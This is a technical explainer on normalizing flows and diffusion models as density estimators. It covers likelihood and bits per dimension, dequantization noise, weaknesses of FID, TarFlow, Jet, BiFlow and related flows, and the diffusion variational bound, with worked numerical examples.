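# Normalizing flows, diffusion models and flow matching as density estimators: likelihood, sample quality, cost and use as a safety signal

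## What a density estimator computes and how it is scored

A density estimator is a statistical model that learns from examples which values of a quantity are common and which are rare. The quantity can be a single measurement, a photograph or the position of a robot's joints. After training, the model can produce new examples and assign any input a number for how probable it is. This number can serve as an alarm, since an input with a very low value may be unlike anything the surrounding system learned from.

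Histograms and similar classical density estimators often fail in very high dimensions, as Duarte, Seljak and Terao note in their review *Machine Learning* (2025). Even a 32×32 colour image has 3,072 coordinates (1,024 pixels with three colour values each). Neural networks work better on such data, and the main families are normalizing flows, which reshape random noise through an invertible network; diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data; and flow matching, which learns the velocity at which noise must move to become data.

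Any such model has three tasks: drawing samples, scoring a given point, and training. A family may need little compute for one task and a lot for another. The PixelCNN, an image model from *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016), predicts each pixel from the pixels before it. Training and scoring run in parallel across the image because all the pixels are known. Sampling goes pixel by pixel because the network needs each result as input for the next. Generative adversarial networks, which train a generator against a classifier, draw samples quickly but give no usable density. *Joint Distillation for Fast Likelihood Evaluation and Sampling in Flow-based Models* (Ai, He and colleagues, 2025) studies models that train by plain regression, need 100 to 1,000 network runs to draw a good sample, and need more compute to score a point than to draw a sample.

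### Density, likelihood and training

A probability density gives the probability per unit of volume at each point, or per unit of length when there is only one coordinate. For example, a random number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.5 has a density of 2 throughout that interval, so a density can exceed 1. The number falls between 0.1 and 0.2 with probability 0.2, but it equals exactly 0.1 with probability zero.

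Densities over thousands of coordinates become too large or too small for a computer to store, so people work with their logarithms. The log-likelihood of a point is the logarithm of the density the model assigns to it. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the same number with its sign reversed, so lower is better. The unit is nats for natural logarithms and bits for base-2 logarithms; one bit is about 0.693 nats.

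Training by maximum likelihood means adjusting the model until the average log-likelihood of the training examples is as high as possible. This has a close link to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. With p for the true distribution and q for the model's,

KL(p‖q) = average over p of [log p(x) − log q(x)].

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The model does not affect log p, so raising the average of log q lowers the divergence by the same amount. For photographs, nobody knows the average of log p. Log-likelihoods can therefore show which of two models has the lower divergence, but not how large either divergence is.

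The average has to come from examples the model did not train on. Duarte and colleagues point out that, without constraints, a sufficiently flexible model converges on infinitely thin spikes, one at each training example. That solution has the highest possible likelihood on the training set and the lowest possible on a test set. The KL divergence is asymmetric. In a toy experiment in *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015), Theis, van den Oord and Bethge fitted a single bell curve to data with several clusters. Maximum likelihood gave a wide curve that covered all the data and much of the empty space between the clusters, whereas two other training criteria gave a curve that fitted one cluster well and missed the others.

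### What a change of coordinates does to a density

Let u be a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that its density is 1. Stretch the axis by 2, with x = 2u. Now x lies evenly between 0 and 2, and its density is one half. The same probability covers twice the length. In general,

density of x = density of u ÷ |dx/du|,

and this is the change-of-variables rule. With many coordinates, the stretch factor becomes the absolute determinant of the Jacobian, the matrix of all partial derivatives of the map. Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019), in *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference*, explain the determinant as a ratio of volumes: where the map expands a small neighbourhood the density falls, and where it contracts one the density rises. For a chain of maps the determinants multiply, so their logarithms add up. (For a point that moves continuously, an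 integral along its path replaces the sum.) Drawing a sample requires only the map from u to x, while scoring requires the inverse map and its determinant.

Rescaling data can change its density enormously in high dimensions. Stretching all 3,072 coordinates of a small picture by 2 divides the density by 2 to the power 3,072, although the pictures are the same. Image models usually rescale pixel values from the range 0–255 to the range −1 to 1. *Improved Techniques for Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Diffusion ODEs* (Zheng, Lu and colleagues, 2023) corrects for this with a term of log 128 per coordinate, which is exactly 7 bits. Without the correction, a model whose true score is 3 bits per coordinate would appear to score −4.

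An uneven stretch can change which of two points has the higher density. If u is again spread evenly and x = u², the density of x is 1/(2u), which is 5 at u = 0.1 and about 0.56 at u = 0.9. The two points are equally dense in u, but in x the first is nine times as dense as the second.

### Bits per dimension, and noise on whole-number pixels

Bits per dimension (BPD) makes images of different sizes comparable. It is the negative log-likelihood in bits divided by the number of coordinates d:

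BPD = −log P(x) ÷ (d × log 2),

averaged over a test set. For a 32×32 colour picture, 1 BPD corresponds to 3,072 × 0.693, or about 2,129 nats. The reference model of Ai and colleagues scores 3.12 BPD on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of such pictures, which is about 6,644 nats per picture. BPD also has a reading in terms of file size: it is the number of bits that an ideal compression program built on the model would spend on each colour value. At 3.12 BPD a picture takes about 1,200 bytes, against 3,072 uncompressed. A model that treats all 256 colour values as equally likely scores exactly 8.00.

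The best network in *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* reached 3.00 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, and *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (Shen, Gan and Ling, 2025) reports 2.50. A difference of 0.01 bits per dimension is about 21 nats per image, which changes the density by a factor of more than a billion.

Stored pixels are whole numbers, so a model fitted to them directly can reach an arbitrarily high density without learning anything about images. It could place a spike of width w on each of the 256 values, with density 1/(256w) on the spikes and zero in between. As w shrinks, the density at every pixel grows without limit, on test images as much as on training images. The usual remedy is dequantization, which adds random noise to the pixels before fitting or scoring a density. Uniform noise between 0 and 1 spreads each whole number over an interval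 of length 1, so thin spikes no longer improve the score.

Theis and colleagues show why BPD measured on noisy pixels is meaningful. Let Q(x) be the total probability that the model places on the unit cube of noisy versions of an image x with whole-number pixel values. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a logarithm is never above the logarithm of the average, so the average log-density over the cube is never above log Q(x). The measured BPD can therefore overstate the number of bits per dimension the model needs to compress the original images, but cannot understate it. Since Q(x) is a probability, it is at most 1, so a correct calculation cannot give a BPD below zero. A lower BPD is better only if the estimate is valid. Ai and colleagues got a BPD of −9.93, which they mark as invalid, when they evaluated their 3.12 BPD model in 8 steps instead of 1,024.

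The shape of the noise also affects the score. Zheng and colleagues tested one trained CIFAR-10 model with two kinds of noise, without retraining it. With uniform noise it scored 2.81 BPD. With noise from a truncated normal distribution, chosen to match the faint noise on the model's training data, it scored 2.60, and averaging over 20 noise draws per picture instead of one lowered that to 2.56. Bond-Taylor, Leach and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Generative Modelling*, list two well-known models, RealNVP and Glow, at 3.49 and 3.35. The difference between these two architectures is 0.14, smaller than the 0.21 difference that Zheng and colleagues found by changing the noise.

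### Judging samples, and counting the cost

BPD requires a density. For models that only draw samples, and for anyone who cares mostly about how the samples look, the customary measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). To compute it, one runs a set of real images and a set of generated ones through Inception-v3, a network trained to classify photographs, and records 2,048 internal numbers for each image. One then fits a multivariate bell curve (a Gaussian) to each set and takes the distance between the two:

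FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the means, Σ₁ and Σ₂ the covariance matrices, and Tr the sum of the diagonal entries. Lower is better.

This formula uses only means and covariances, and very different sets of images can share them. Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, started from random noise and optimized 512 images solely to match the mean and covariance of real ImageNet photographs. The images remained unrecognizable noise but scored 24.7, better than the 58.6 scored by 512 real photographs held back for comparison.

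That poor score for real photographs comes largely from the small sample. In another of Chen's comparisons, two sets of real CIFAR-10 images had an FID of 24.3 with 2,000 images per set and 1.99 with 25,000, so FID values from different sample sizes are not comparable. *MIND* (2026) attributes this to the covariance matrix, which has 2,048 rows and columns and needs at least that many images; in practice people use 10,000 or 50,000. According to *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026), the effect can still alter comparisons between models at practical sample sizes.

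FID has other gaps. It uses Inception, which was trained to recognize objects, and *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) argues that such training teaches a network to disregard texture and sharpness, which people notice. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (2026) objects that a single distance mixes realism with variety, so a model with a few perfect pictures and a model with many mediocre ones can get the same score. A low score also no longer shows that a generator's pictures look real. In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) report that ImageNet's own validation images score 1.68 against its training images, while many recent generators score around 1.5 or less even though their pictures are clearly distinguishable from real ones. They brought a one-step generator to 0.72 by training on the FID formula itself.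 FID can still help identify a bad model, but small differences between low scores are hard to interpret, and FID does not give the density of any particular image.

Computation is usually measured by the number of function evaluations (NFE), which counts the network runs needed for one sample or one likelihood. NFE is convenient because it does not depend on the hardware, but it omits the size of the network and the work done in each run. This omission matters most for likelihoods, because each step also needs the divergence of the velocity field, the rate at which the flow expands or contracts volume. Ai and colleagues note that calculating the divergence exactly takes a number of backward passes proportional to the number of coordinates. A random estimate takes much less computation but adds noise to the answer. A model can also have different NFEs for likelihoods and samples. The reference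 model of Ai and colleagues used 1,024 steps for its 3.12 BPD and 200 for its FID of 2.60.

### Which number a use needs, and what it is a density of

Lossless compression needs an exact likelihood for every file, because the likelihood determines the code length. Several methods for fine-tuning a generator by reinforcement learning also need likelihoods for individual outputs, as does scientific work in which a trained model replaces a simulator whose likelihood is intractable.

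An alarm for unusual inputs needs only scores that rank the inputs correctly. Any transformation of the scores that preserves their order doesn't change the alarm's hits or false alarms, as long as the threshold is transformed the same way. A bound on the likelihood works if the gap between the bound and the true likelihood is about the same for every input, but if the gap varies, the ranking can change.

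Comparing two models requires only an average over a test set, where random errors in individual values largely cancel. Generating images requires samples but no density values. Theis and colleagues conclude that a model that does well on one criterion may not do well on another, and that people should evaluate a model directly on its intended application.

Before relying on a density, one should also ask what it is a density of. For images, several answers are possible:

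- **Clean pixels.** These are whole numbers, so strictly they have probabilities and no density.
- **Pixels with noise added.** This is what most image models score. Zheng and colleagues describe a further wrinkle: for numerical reasons, training stops at a small but nonzero noise level, so the fitted density belongs to slightly noisy data even when people evaluate it on other inputs.
- **Latent codes.** An autoencoder is a pair of networks that compresses an input to a short code and rebuilds the input from it. Duarte and colleagues describe models that fit a density to the codes. An odd input can have an ordinary code if the encoder discards whatever was odd about it, so a separate check on the rebuilt input is necessary.
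- **Activations.** A trained network computes a vector of internal numbers for each input, its representation, and one can fit a density to those vectors. Two inputs with the same vector then get the same score, however different they look.

Even when models are scored on plain pixels, the results depend on how the images were prepared. *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* reports that downsized ImageNet images are harder to compress than CIFAR-10 images, partly because the resizing method blurs them less, which makes neighbouring pixels less predictable. The paper therefore provides its resized files so that other models can be scored on exactly the same pixels.

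## Normalizing flows: an invertible network with a computable volume change

A normalizing flow applies the change-of-variables rule with a neural network as the map. The network f takes a data point x to a point z with the same number of coordinates. Training adjusts f until the z values of the training data look like draws from a standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1 in every coordinate. The log-likelihood is

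log p(x) = log p₀(f(x)) + log |det J(x)|,

where p₀ is the Gaussian density and J is the Jacobian of f at x. To draw a sample, one picks a z from the Gaussian and runs the network backwards. The formula contains no bound and no random estimate, which is why people call the likelihood of a flow exact. The word covers only the arithmetic: a flow can still fit the data badly, and it can give high densities to inputs unlike anything it trained on.

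The network must have an inverse, and the determinant of its Jacobian must take little computation. The number of operations needed to compute the determinant of an N×N matrix typically grows with N³ (Patacchiola, Shysheya and colleagues, 2024, *Transformer Neural Autoregressive Flows*). A 32×32 colour picture has 3,072 coordinates, so one determinant would take about 29 billion operations, and training needs one for every picture at every step. Much of the work on flows has gone into avoiding this computation.

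### Why a triangular Jacobian is cheap

If the coordinates have a fixed order and output i depends only on inputs 1 to i, every Jacobian entry in row i and column j with j greater than i is zero, so the matrix is lower triangular.

A determinant is a signed sum of products, each of which takes one entry from every row without using any column twice. In row 1 the only nonzero entry is in column 1, so a nonzero product must use it. Row 2 has nonzero entries only in columns 1 and 2, and column 1 is taken, so the product must use column 2. Repeating this for each row leaves only the product of the diagonal entries. (With two coordinates the determinant is ad − bc, and b is zero.) The log of the determinant's absolute value is therefore a sum, with 3,072 terms for the small picture.

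The entries below the diagonal don't affect the determinant, so we don't need to compute them, and the network that produces them can be any size.

### Coupling layers and autoregressive layers

Coupling layers go back to NICE, a flow from 2014. Split the coordinates into two halves, xₐ and x_b, and let a network compute a shift μ and a log-scale α from the first half:

zₐ = xₐ
z_b = (x_b − μ(xₐ)) · exp(−α(xₐ)).

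The diagonal of the Jacobian holds ones for the first half and exp(−α) for the second, so the log-determinant is minus the sum of the α values. The inverse is x_b = z_b · exp(α(zₐ)) + μ(zₐ). Since zₐ equals xₐ, a forward pass through the network gives μ and α in both directions, so the network itself does not have to be inverted. Scoring and sampling therefore take the same amount of computation, and both run in parallel across the image.

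NICE used only the shift, so its coupling layers preserved volume. RealNVP added the scale, and Glow (2018) added learned invertible channel mixing between the layers. Every coupling layer leaves half its input unchanged, so a useful flow needs many layers with different splits.

An autoregressive layer changes each coordinate using all the coordinates before it:

zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ(x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)) · exp(−αᵢ(x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)).

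This design, which *Normalizing Trajectory Models* (2026) lists as common, is the masked autoregressive flow (MAF). Like the PixelCNN, it can score a point in one pass with a suitably masked network, but it samples one coordinate at a time. The inverse autoregressive flow (IAF) computes μ and α from the earlier z values instead, so it samples in one pass but scores outside points one coordinate at a time. It can still score its own samples quickly because their z values are already known, which suits variational inference, the purpose it was designed for.

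| Layer | μ and α depend on | Scoring a given point | Drawing a sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupling (NICE, RealNVP, Glow) | the unchanged half | parallel | parallel |
| MAF | earlier data coordinates | parallel | sequential |
| IAF | earlier noise coordinates | sequential | parallel |

### One layer by hand

Take a flow with two coordinates and a single layer:

z₁ = x₁
z₂ = (x₂ − 2x₁) · exp(−0.5).

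Here μ is 2x₁ and α is 0.5. With two coordinates, the coupling and autoregressive designs are the same. Computing the log-density at (1, 2.5) takes four steps.

1. Map the point. z₁ = 1, and z₂ = (2.5 − 2) × 0.607 = 0.303.
2. Score z under the Gaussian. log p₀(z) = −log(2π) − (1² + 0.303²)/2 = −1.838 − 0.546 = −2.384.
3. Find the volume change. The Jacobian has the rows (1, 0) and (−1.213, 0.607). Its determinant is 1 × 0.607, with logarithm −0.5, and the −1.213 drops out.
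4. Add. −2.384 − 0.5 = −2.884, which is a density of about 0.056.

To go back, x₂ = 0.303 × exp(0.5) + 2 × 1 = 2.5.

Equivalently, under this layer x₁ is a standard Gaussian and, given x₁, x₂ is Gaussian with mean 2x₁ and standard deviation exp(0.5), about 1.65. Any single layer of this kind with a Gaussian base makes each coordinate Gaussian given the earlier ones, so the distribution of x₂ for a fixed x₁ can't have two separate peaks.

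Stacking layers in alternating order removes the limit, and *STARFlow* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sketches a proof. With two layers in opposite orders, every coordinate except the last follows an infinite mixture of Gaussians, which can approximate any continuous density. A third layer handles the last coordinate. The proof shows that suitable layers exist, but not that training will find them.

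### Good likelihoods, weak samples, and a return

For some years flows were a standard choice for density estimation, but their images looked worse than those from adversarial networks and, later, diffusion models. Interest declined around 2021 and 2022, according to *Image Generation Models* (2026). Around the end of 2024, two groups rebuilt flows around the Transformer, the type of network behind language models. One group used coupling layers and the other used autoregressive layers.

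*Jet* (Kolesnikov, Pinto and Tschannen, 2024) removes nearly everything that earlier flows had added to the coupling layer. It cuts an image into patches, and in each layer a Vision Transformer computes the shift and scale for one half of the layer's input from the other half. The scale is twice a sigmoid, so it stays between 0 and 2. The last weights of each Transformer start at zero, so every scale starts at 1 and every shift at 0, and the untrained flow leaves its input unchanged.

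On ImageNet images reduced to 64×64, Jet scored 3.66 BPD, against 3.69 for Flow++, the best earlier coupling flow. At 32×32 it did worse than Flow++, with 3.93 against 3.86, because it overfit the 1.2 million training images. Some of the largest networks in the 32×32 experiments scored above 4.2. After pretraining on ImageNet-21k, which has more than ten times as many images, Jet reached 3.58 at 64×64 and 3.86 at 32×32. On CIFAR-10 the pretrained model scored 3.02, against 3.08 for Flow++.

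The ablations are more informative about how to build a flow than these small margins are. Kolesnikov and colleagues used the same uniform noise throughout, so the scores are comparable. Scores are for 64×64 ImageNet unless stated otherwise.

- The best convolutional version reached 3.73 BPD and the best Transformer version 3.66. The convolutional networks lacked the multiscale structure that earlier flows gave them, and the gap might shrink with it.
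- Splitting only by patches gave 3.79 at best, and splitting only the channels within each patch gave 3.74. Four channel splits to every patch split gave 3.72.
- Glow's learned mixing layer made the score slightly worse (3.741 against 3.720), and so did its normalization layer (3.727).
- A learned noise distribution for dequantization, which Flow++ had introduced, brought no significant gain.
- On 32×32 ImageNet-21k, 32 coupling layers with Transformers four blocks deep scored 3.59, while 128 layers with one-block Transformers scored 3.71 for roughly the same computation.

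Many accelerators multiply matrices in half precision by default, which destroys much of the random noise added to the pixels and makes the likelihood look better than it is. Jet avoids this by using full precision for the steps that split and merge the data. Its samples were better than those of earlier coupling flows but worse than those of the best models of other kinds.

### TarFlow: causal Transformers, noise, denoising and guidance

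The autoregressive design came from Apple. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models*, present TarFlow, a masked autoregressive flow that works on patches instead of single coordinates. A 64×64 colour picture in 2×2 patches becomes a sequence of 1,024 patches with 12 numbers each. In each block a causal Transformer, in which every position receives information only from earlier positions, computes μ and α for each patch. The next block runs through the patches in reverse order. The training loss, apart from a constant, is

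½‖z‖² + sum of all α values.

The ½‖z‖² term pulls the data towards the centre of the Gaussian. The sum of the α values stops the network from doing this just by shrinking everything, because shrinking requires large α.

TarFlow reached 2.99 BPD on 64×64 ImageNet, where the previous best was 3.20, from a diffusion-type model. The difference is about 2,600 bits per picture over 12,288 coordinates. The autoregressive structure accounts for part of TarFlow's sample quality. In a comparison at similar training compute, TarFlow had an FID of 5.7, compared with 20.4 for a coupling version and 51.0 for a version that, like NICE, only shifts. A single-block version failed, with an FID of 267, as expected from the limit on single layers.

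The model that reached 2.99 BPD was trained on pixels with the usual uniform noise. When Zhai and colleagues tried to sample after this kind of training, they met constant numerical errors and got no sensible pictures. Their best FIDs, 2.66 at 64×64 and 5.03 at 128×128, come from other models trained on pictures with Gaussian noise, whose standard deviation σ was 0.05 at the smaller size and 0.15 at the larger, on a pixel scale from −1 to 1. A σ of 0.05 is about six of the 256 brightness levels, and more than twenty times the spread of the uniform noise. Gaussian noise likely helps because, without it, the inverse network learns only from a finite set of points and then has to handle every z that the Gaussian prior can produce.

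A flow that trains on noisy pictures draws noisy pictures, so TarFlow adds a cleaning step. For Gaussian noise, Tweedie's formula gives the average of all clean pictures x that could lie behind a noisy picture y:

average of x given y = y + σ² · ∇ log p(y).

The gradient ∇ log p(y) points in the direction where the density rises fastest. TarFlow computes this gradient by differentiating its own log-likelihood, so it needs no second network.

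The FIDs also depend on guidance, a technique from diffusion models. At every patch the network predicts μ and α twice, with and without the class label, and the sampler moves the values further in the direction the label shifts them. In the comparison of layer types, guidance lowered TarFlow's FID from 25.3 to 5.7. It also changes the distribution of the samples, so the trained density no longer describes them. The guided map is still triangular, so one could compute a density for the guided sampler by putting the guided α values into the formula. Gu and colleagues found that extrapolating μ and α was unstable at high guidance strengths and replaced it with a closed formula for the guided Gaussian.

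In *Normalizing Flow Maps*, Ruscio, Hitge and colleagues (2026) tried and failed to reproduce the FID of 2.90 that Zhai and colleagues report for a medium-sized TarFlow. They found no official checkpoints and no successful reproduction by anyone else.

### The catch in training on noised data

The change-of-variables formula covers the path from the Gaussian z to the noisy picture y, but leaves out the volume change of the cleaning step that follows. Ruscio and colleagues, whose own model aims at a density for clean samples, point out that a flow trained with noise augmentation therefore has an exact likelihood for the noisy picture but none for the clean picture it outputs.

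The layer from the worked example shows the size of the effect. Suppose it came from training on data with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3, and the sampler has just produced (1, 2.5). The gradient of the log-density there is (−0.632, −0.184). Multiplying by σ² = 0.09 and adding moves the point to (0.943, 2.483). Three log-densities are now in play:

- −2.884 is the density of the noisy point among the flow's noisy outputs.
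- −2.848 is what the flow gives for the cleaned point, again as a member of the noisy distribution.
- −2.593 is the density of the cleaned point among cleaned outputs. The cleaning step shrinks areas by a factor of 0.747, and −2.884 − log 0.747 = −2.593.

Even the last number is not the density of the real data, because Tweedie's formula returns averages, which are less spread out than the data.

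In this example the correction is easy to compute because the cleaning step is linear and has two coordinates. For an image, the correction requires the determinant of a matrix built from all second derivatives of log p. That matrix is not triangular, and the cleaning step may not have an inverse.

How much this matters depends on the use. An alarm can add the same noise to each incoming input and score the result, which gives a consistent density of noised data. Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning and reweighting samples against a known energy function both require the density of the finished sample, which the flow does not give. Compression requires the probability of whole-number pixel values, and Zhai and colleagues concede that a density learned with Gaussian noise is harder to convert into such a probability.

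Training without the noise keeps the likelihood valid but makes the samples much worse. Ruscio and colleagues trained an improved version of TarFlow both ways on CIFAR-10, and its FID was 6.55 with noise and cleaning and 40.83 when trained on clean data.

STARFlow's density also doesn't apply directly to its final images. The flow models the latent codes of a pretrained autoencoder, with noise of σ = 0.3 added to the codes, and has most of its layers in one deep block followed by a few shallow ones. Instead of applying Tweedie's formula, Gu and colleagues retrained the decoder to turn noisy codes directly into clean images, which lowered the FID on 256×256 ImageNet from 2.96 to 2.40. The flow therefore gives the density of a noisy latent code, and the decoder has no tractable density.

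### Cleaning in several steps

Choosing σ involves a trade-off that *Normalizing Flows with Iterative Denoising* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calls the noise dilemma. With little noise, the model generates objects with rich texture but poor structure. With a lot of noise, it gets the overall structure right, but the result is blurred because a single application of Tweedie's formula averages over many possible clean images.

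Their model, released in April 2026 under the name iTARFlow, trains one flow at all noise levels from 0.01 up to a maximum of between 0.3 and 0.7, and the network takes the noise level t as an extra input. Sampling starts with an autoregressive pass that draws a picture at the maximum level. The model then removes the noise in small steps along

dx = −t · ∇ log p(x, t) dt,

with a fresh gradient from the flow at each level. Five steps already give good-looking pictures, and ten are enough for the best FID. This second phase treats all patches in parallel.

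The FID fell from TarFlow's 2.66 to 1.68 at 64×64, and from 5.03 to 2.44 at 128×128. At 256×256 it was 3.32 in pixel space and 2.32 on latent codes. Diffusion models remain ahead at all these sizes, though only slightly at 64×64, where one of them has an FID of 1.55.

Nearly all of the gain comes from the cleaning. Chen and colleagues took noisy samples from an ordinary small TarFlow with noise of 0.3 and cleaned them in two ways. One-step cleaning gave an FID of 5.22, and cleaning with the separately trained iTARFlow gave 2.08, almost the same as the full iTARFlow's 2.05. The pictures thus improved because more of the generation happened in the cleaning phase, which the flow's triangular determinant does not cover.

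Some of the 50,000 images used to compute the 256×256 score had entirely black backgrounds. Others were blurred, usually with a distortion at the bottom right, where the sampler begins. The first patch has no earlier patches to guide it, and an error there can spread to the rest. Each denoising step differentiates through the whole network, which takes a lot of memory.

### Slow sampling, and a reverse model that learns the way back

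A TarFlow with eight blocks and 256 patches needs 2,048 sequential steps to generate one picture, plus a gradient computation for the cleaning step. Lu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Bidirectional Normalizing Flow*, measured 2.2 seconds per picture for STARFlow on one Nvidia H200 GPU. Their model, BiFlow, takes about 2 milliseconds, plus 2.7 milliseconds for the autoencoder's decoder.

BiFlow replaces the exact inverse with a learned one. It trains a forward flow, again an improved TarFlow on noisy latent codes, by maximum likelihood and then freezes its weights. (Lu and colleagues also abbreviate this flow to iTARFlow, but it has no iterative denoising.) A second Transformer learns to map z back to the picture. It has no causal mask, so every patch can draw on every other patch, and it generates the picture in one pass.

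The forward flow provides the training pairs by mapping each real picture x to a known z. Training the reverse model only to reproduce x gave an FID of 43.4 without guidance, slightly better than the 44.5 of the exact inverse. Also matching the reverse model's hidden states to the forward flow's intermediate results, through small learned projections, lowered the FID to 36.9. An extra block takes over the denoising, since the target is the clean code but z was computed from the noisy one.

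BiFlow reaches an FID of 2.39 on 256×256 ImageNet with one network call and 133 million parameters. Sampling with the exact inverse of an improved TarFlow five times the size gives 4.54. BiFlow's last large improvement came from adding a comparison of features from two pretrained image networks to the squared-error loss, which lowered FID with guidance from 6.79 to 2.46. FID also compares features from an image classifier, so some of this improvement may reflect the similarity between the loss and the metric.

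The formula gives the density of the forward flow and of the samples one would get by inverting it exactly, but not of BiFlow's samples, which come from the reverse model. That model is not constrained to be invertible, and its determinant is not easy to compute. It is also an inaccurate inverse of the forward flow. When Lu and colleagues sent real pictures through the forward flow and back, the best version had a mean squared error of 0.111. They report no likelihoods for the generated pictures. One can add noise to a BiFlow sample and score it with the forward flow, but this gives the forward flow's density at the noisy point, which does not determine how often BiFlow would produce the picture.

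An alarm only has to score inputs, so it can use the forward flow alone, which takes one parallel pass per input. Only sampling requires the slow inverse.

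## Diffusion models: training by removing noise, and the bound that results

Diffusion models do not need the invertible network or the easily computed determinant that give a flow its exact density. An ordinary network learns to estimate the noise in a noisy input, and the sampler starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at a time. The idea dates from 2015 but remained obscure until results such as those in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) brought it to prominence. The paper's model, DDPM, reached an FID of 3.17 on CIFAR-10. The trade-off for the less restricted network is that training gives only a lower bound on an input's log-likelihood.

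### Adding noise and learning to predict it

The forward process turns a data point x into a noisy version z:

z = αx + σε,

where ε is standard Gaussian noise with as many coordinates as x. The factors α and σ depend on a time t that runs from 0 (almost clean) to 1 (almost pure noise). The signal-to-noise ratio, SNR = α²/σ², falls all the way along. Many models choose α² + σ² = 1, which keeps the numbers on roughly the same scale at every noise level.

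DDPM adds noise in 1,000 small steps, with a variance that grows from 0.0001 in the first step to 0.02 in the last. Sums of Gaussians are Gaussian, so the formula above jumps from x to any noise level directly, without the steps in between. One round of training then goes as follows:

1. Take a training example x.
2. Draw a random time t and random noise ε.
3. Compute z = αx + σε.
4. Run the network once on z and t to get a noise estimate ε̂.
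5. Adjust the weights to reduce the squared error ‖ε − ε̂‖².

A single network handles all noise levels because it takes t as an input. Its noise estimate gives an estimate of the clean data, x̂ = (z − σε̂)/α. Sampling starts from Gaussian noise. Each step computes x̂, then draws a slightly less noisy z from the Gaussian that the forward process would imply if x̂ were the true x. DDPM needs 1,000 network calls per sample.

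### Why the best noise predictor gives the score

Many clean points could lie behind the same z, each with a different ε, so no network can recover the noise exactly. The squared error is smallest when the output is the average of all the possible values, E[ε | z], as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) sets out. This average determines the score of the noisy data, the gradient of its log-density log q(z):

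∇ log q(z) = −E[ε | z] ÷ σ.

For a known x, z is Gaussian around αx, and the gradient of its log-density is −(z − αx)/σ², which equals −ε/σ. The density q(z) averages these Gaussians over all the data. Differentiating that average and dividing by q(z) gives the gradient of log q(z). This is the average of the individual gradients, weighted by the probability of each x given z, so it equals the average of −ε/σ given z. Substituting it into the formula for x̂ gives Tweedie's formula, which TarFlow uses for its cleaning step, except that the version here has an extra division by α.

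A Gaussian example allows a check by hand. Suppose the data are single numbers with mean 0 and variance 4, and let α = 0.8 and σ = 0.6. The noisy values have variance 0.64 × 4 + 0.36 = 2.92. At z = 2:

- The score of a Gaussian with variance 2.92 is −2/2.92 = −0.685.
- The best noise estimate is the covariance of ε and z, which is σ, divided by the variance of z and multiplied by z: 0.6 × 2/2.92 = 0.411. Dividing by −0.6 gives −0.685 again.
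- The best estimate of the clean value is (2 − 0.6 × 0.411)/0.8 = 2.192. Dividing z by α alone would give 2.5, but the estimate is lower because large values are rarer in the data.

Regressing a network directly on the score is impossible for photographs because nobody knows q(z). Denoising score matching instead regresses the network on −ε/σ, which is known because the training loop samples ε. Kingma, Salimans and colleagues (2021) prove in *Variational Diffusion Models* that the two losses differ only by a constant that does not depend on the network, so the same network minimizes both.

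The constant is not zero. In the example, even the perfect predictor has an average squared error of 1 − 0.36/2.92 = 0.877. A diffusion model's training loss therefore levels off well above zero, and we can't tell from its raw value how far the network is from the best possible one.

### The variational bound in three parts

The sampler defines a probability model. It draws the noisiest point z₁ from a standard Gaussian, passes through ever cleaner points down to z₀, and finally draws x. The density of x is an integral over every chain of noisy points that could have led to it, which is intractable. The forward process supplies a way around this, because it says which chains are plausible for a given x. By Jensen's inequality,

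log p(x) ≥ average over forward chains of [log p(x, chain) − log q(chain | x)].

The right-hand side is the variational bound, also called the ELBO. With the sign reversed, it splits into three losses:

−log p(x) ≤ prior loss + reconstruction loss + diffusion loss.

The prior loss is the KL divergence between the noisiest version of x and a standard Gaussian. It measures how much of x remains at the end of the forward process. In DDPM it is about 0.00001 BPD, and it can be ignored during training.

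The reconstruction loss is the average of −log p(x | z₀), the information needed to recover the exact pixel values from the least noisy version. It depends heavily on how much noise that version contains. Kingma and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 models stayed above 4 BPD when the largest log-SNR was fixed at about 8, as in DDPM's schedule. On a pixel scale from −1 to 1, a log-SNR of 8 leaves noise with a standard deviation of 0.018, or 2.3 brightness levels. Recovering an exact pixel value through that much noise takes about 3.3 bits per coordinate, and the other losses add to that. When they also learned the endpoint during training, the largest log-SNR settled at 13.3, where the noise is a sixth of a brightness level and the reconstruction loss is nearly zero.

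The diffusion loss covers the steps in between. For each step from a time t to a slightly earlier time s, it contains the KL divergence between two Gaussians: the forward process's distribution of z_s given z_t and the true x, and the model's distribution of z_s given z_t. The model uses the same formula with x̂ in place of x, so the two Gaussians have the same variance and differ only in their means. For such a pair, the divergence is the squared distance between the means divided by twice the variance. The schedule's terms then cancel to leave

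½ (SNR(s) − SNR(t)) · ‖x − x̂‖².

Each step's term in the sum is thus the denoising error times the improvement in signal-to-noise ratio. Training does not require computing every term, because one randomly chosen step gives an unbiased estimate of the sum, as *Demystifying Variational Diffusion Models* (2024) explains.

Cleaner inputs are easier to denoise, so cutting a step in half replaces part of its cost with a smaller one. With infinitely many steps the sum becomes an integral:

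diffusion loss = ½ ∫ average ‖x − x̂‖² dSNR.

Kingma and colleagues evaluated one CIFAR-10 model with different numbers of steps. The bound was 7.54 bits per dimension with 10 steps, 2.90 with 100, 2.67 with 1,000 and 2.65 in the limit of infinitely many steps.

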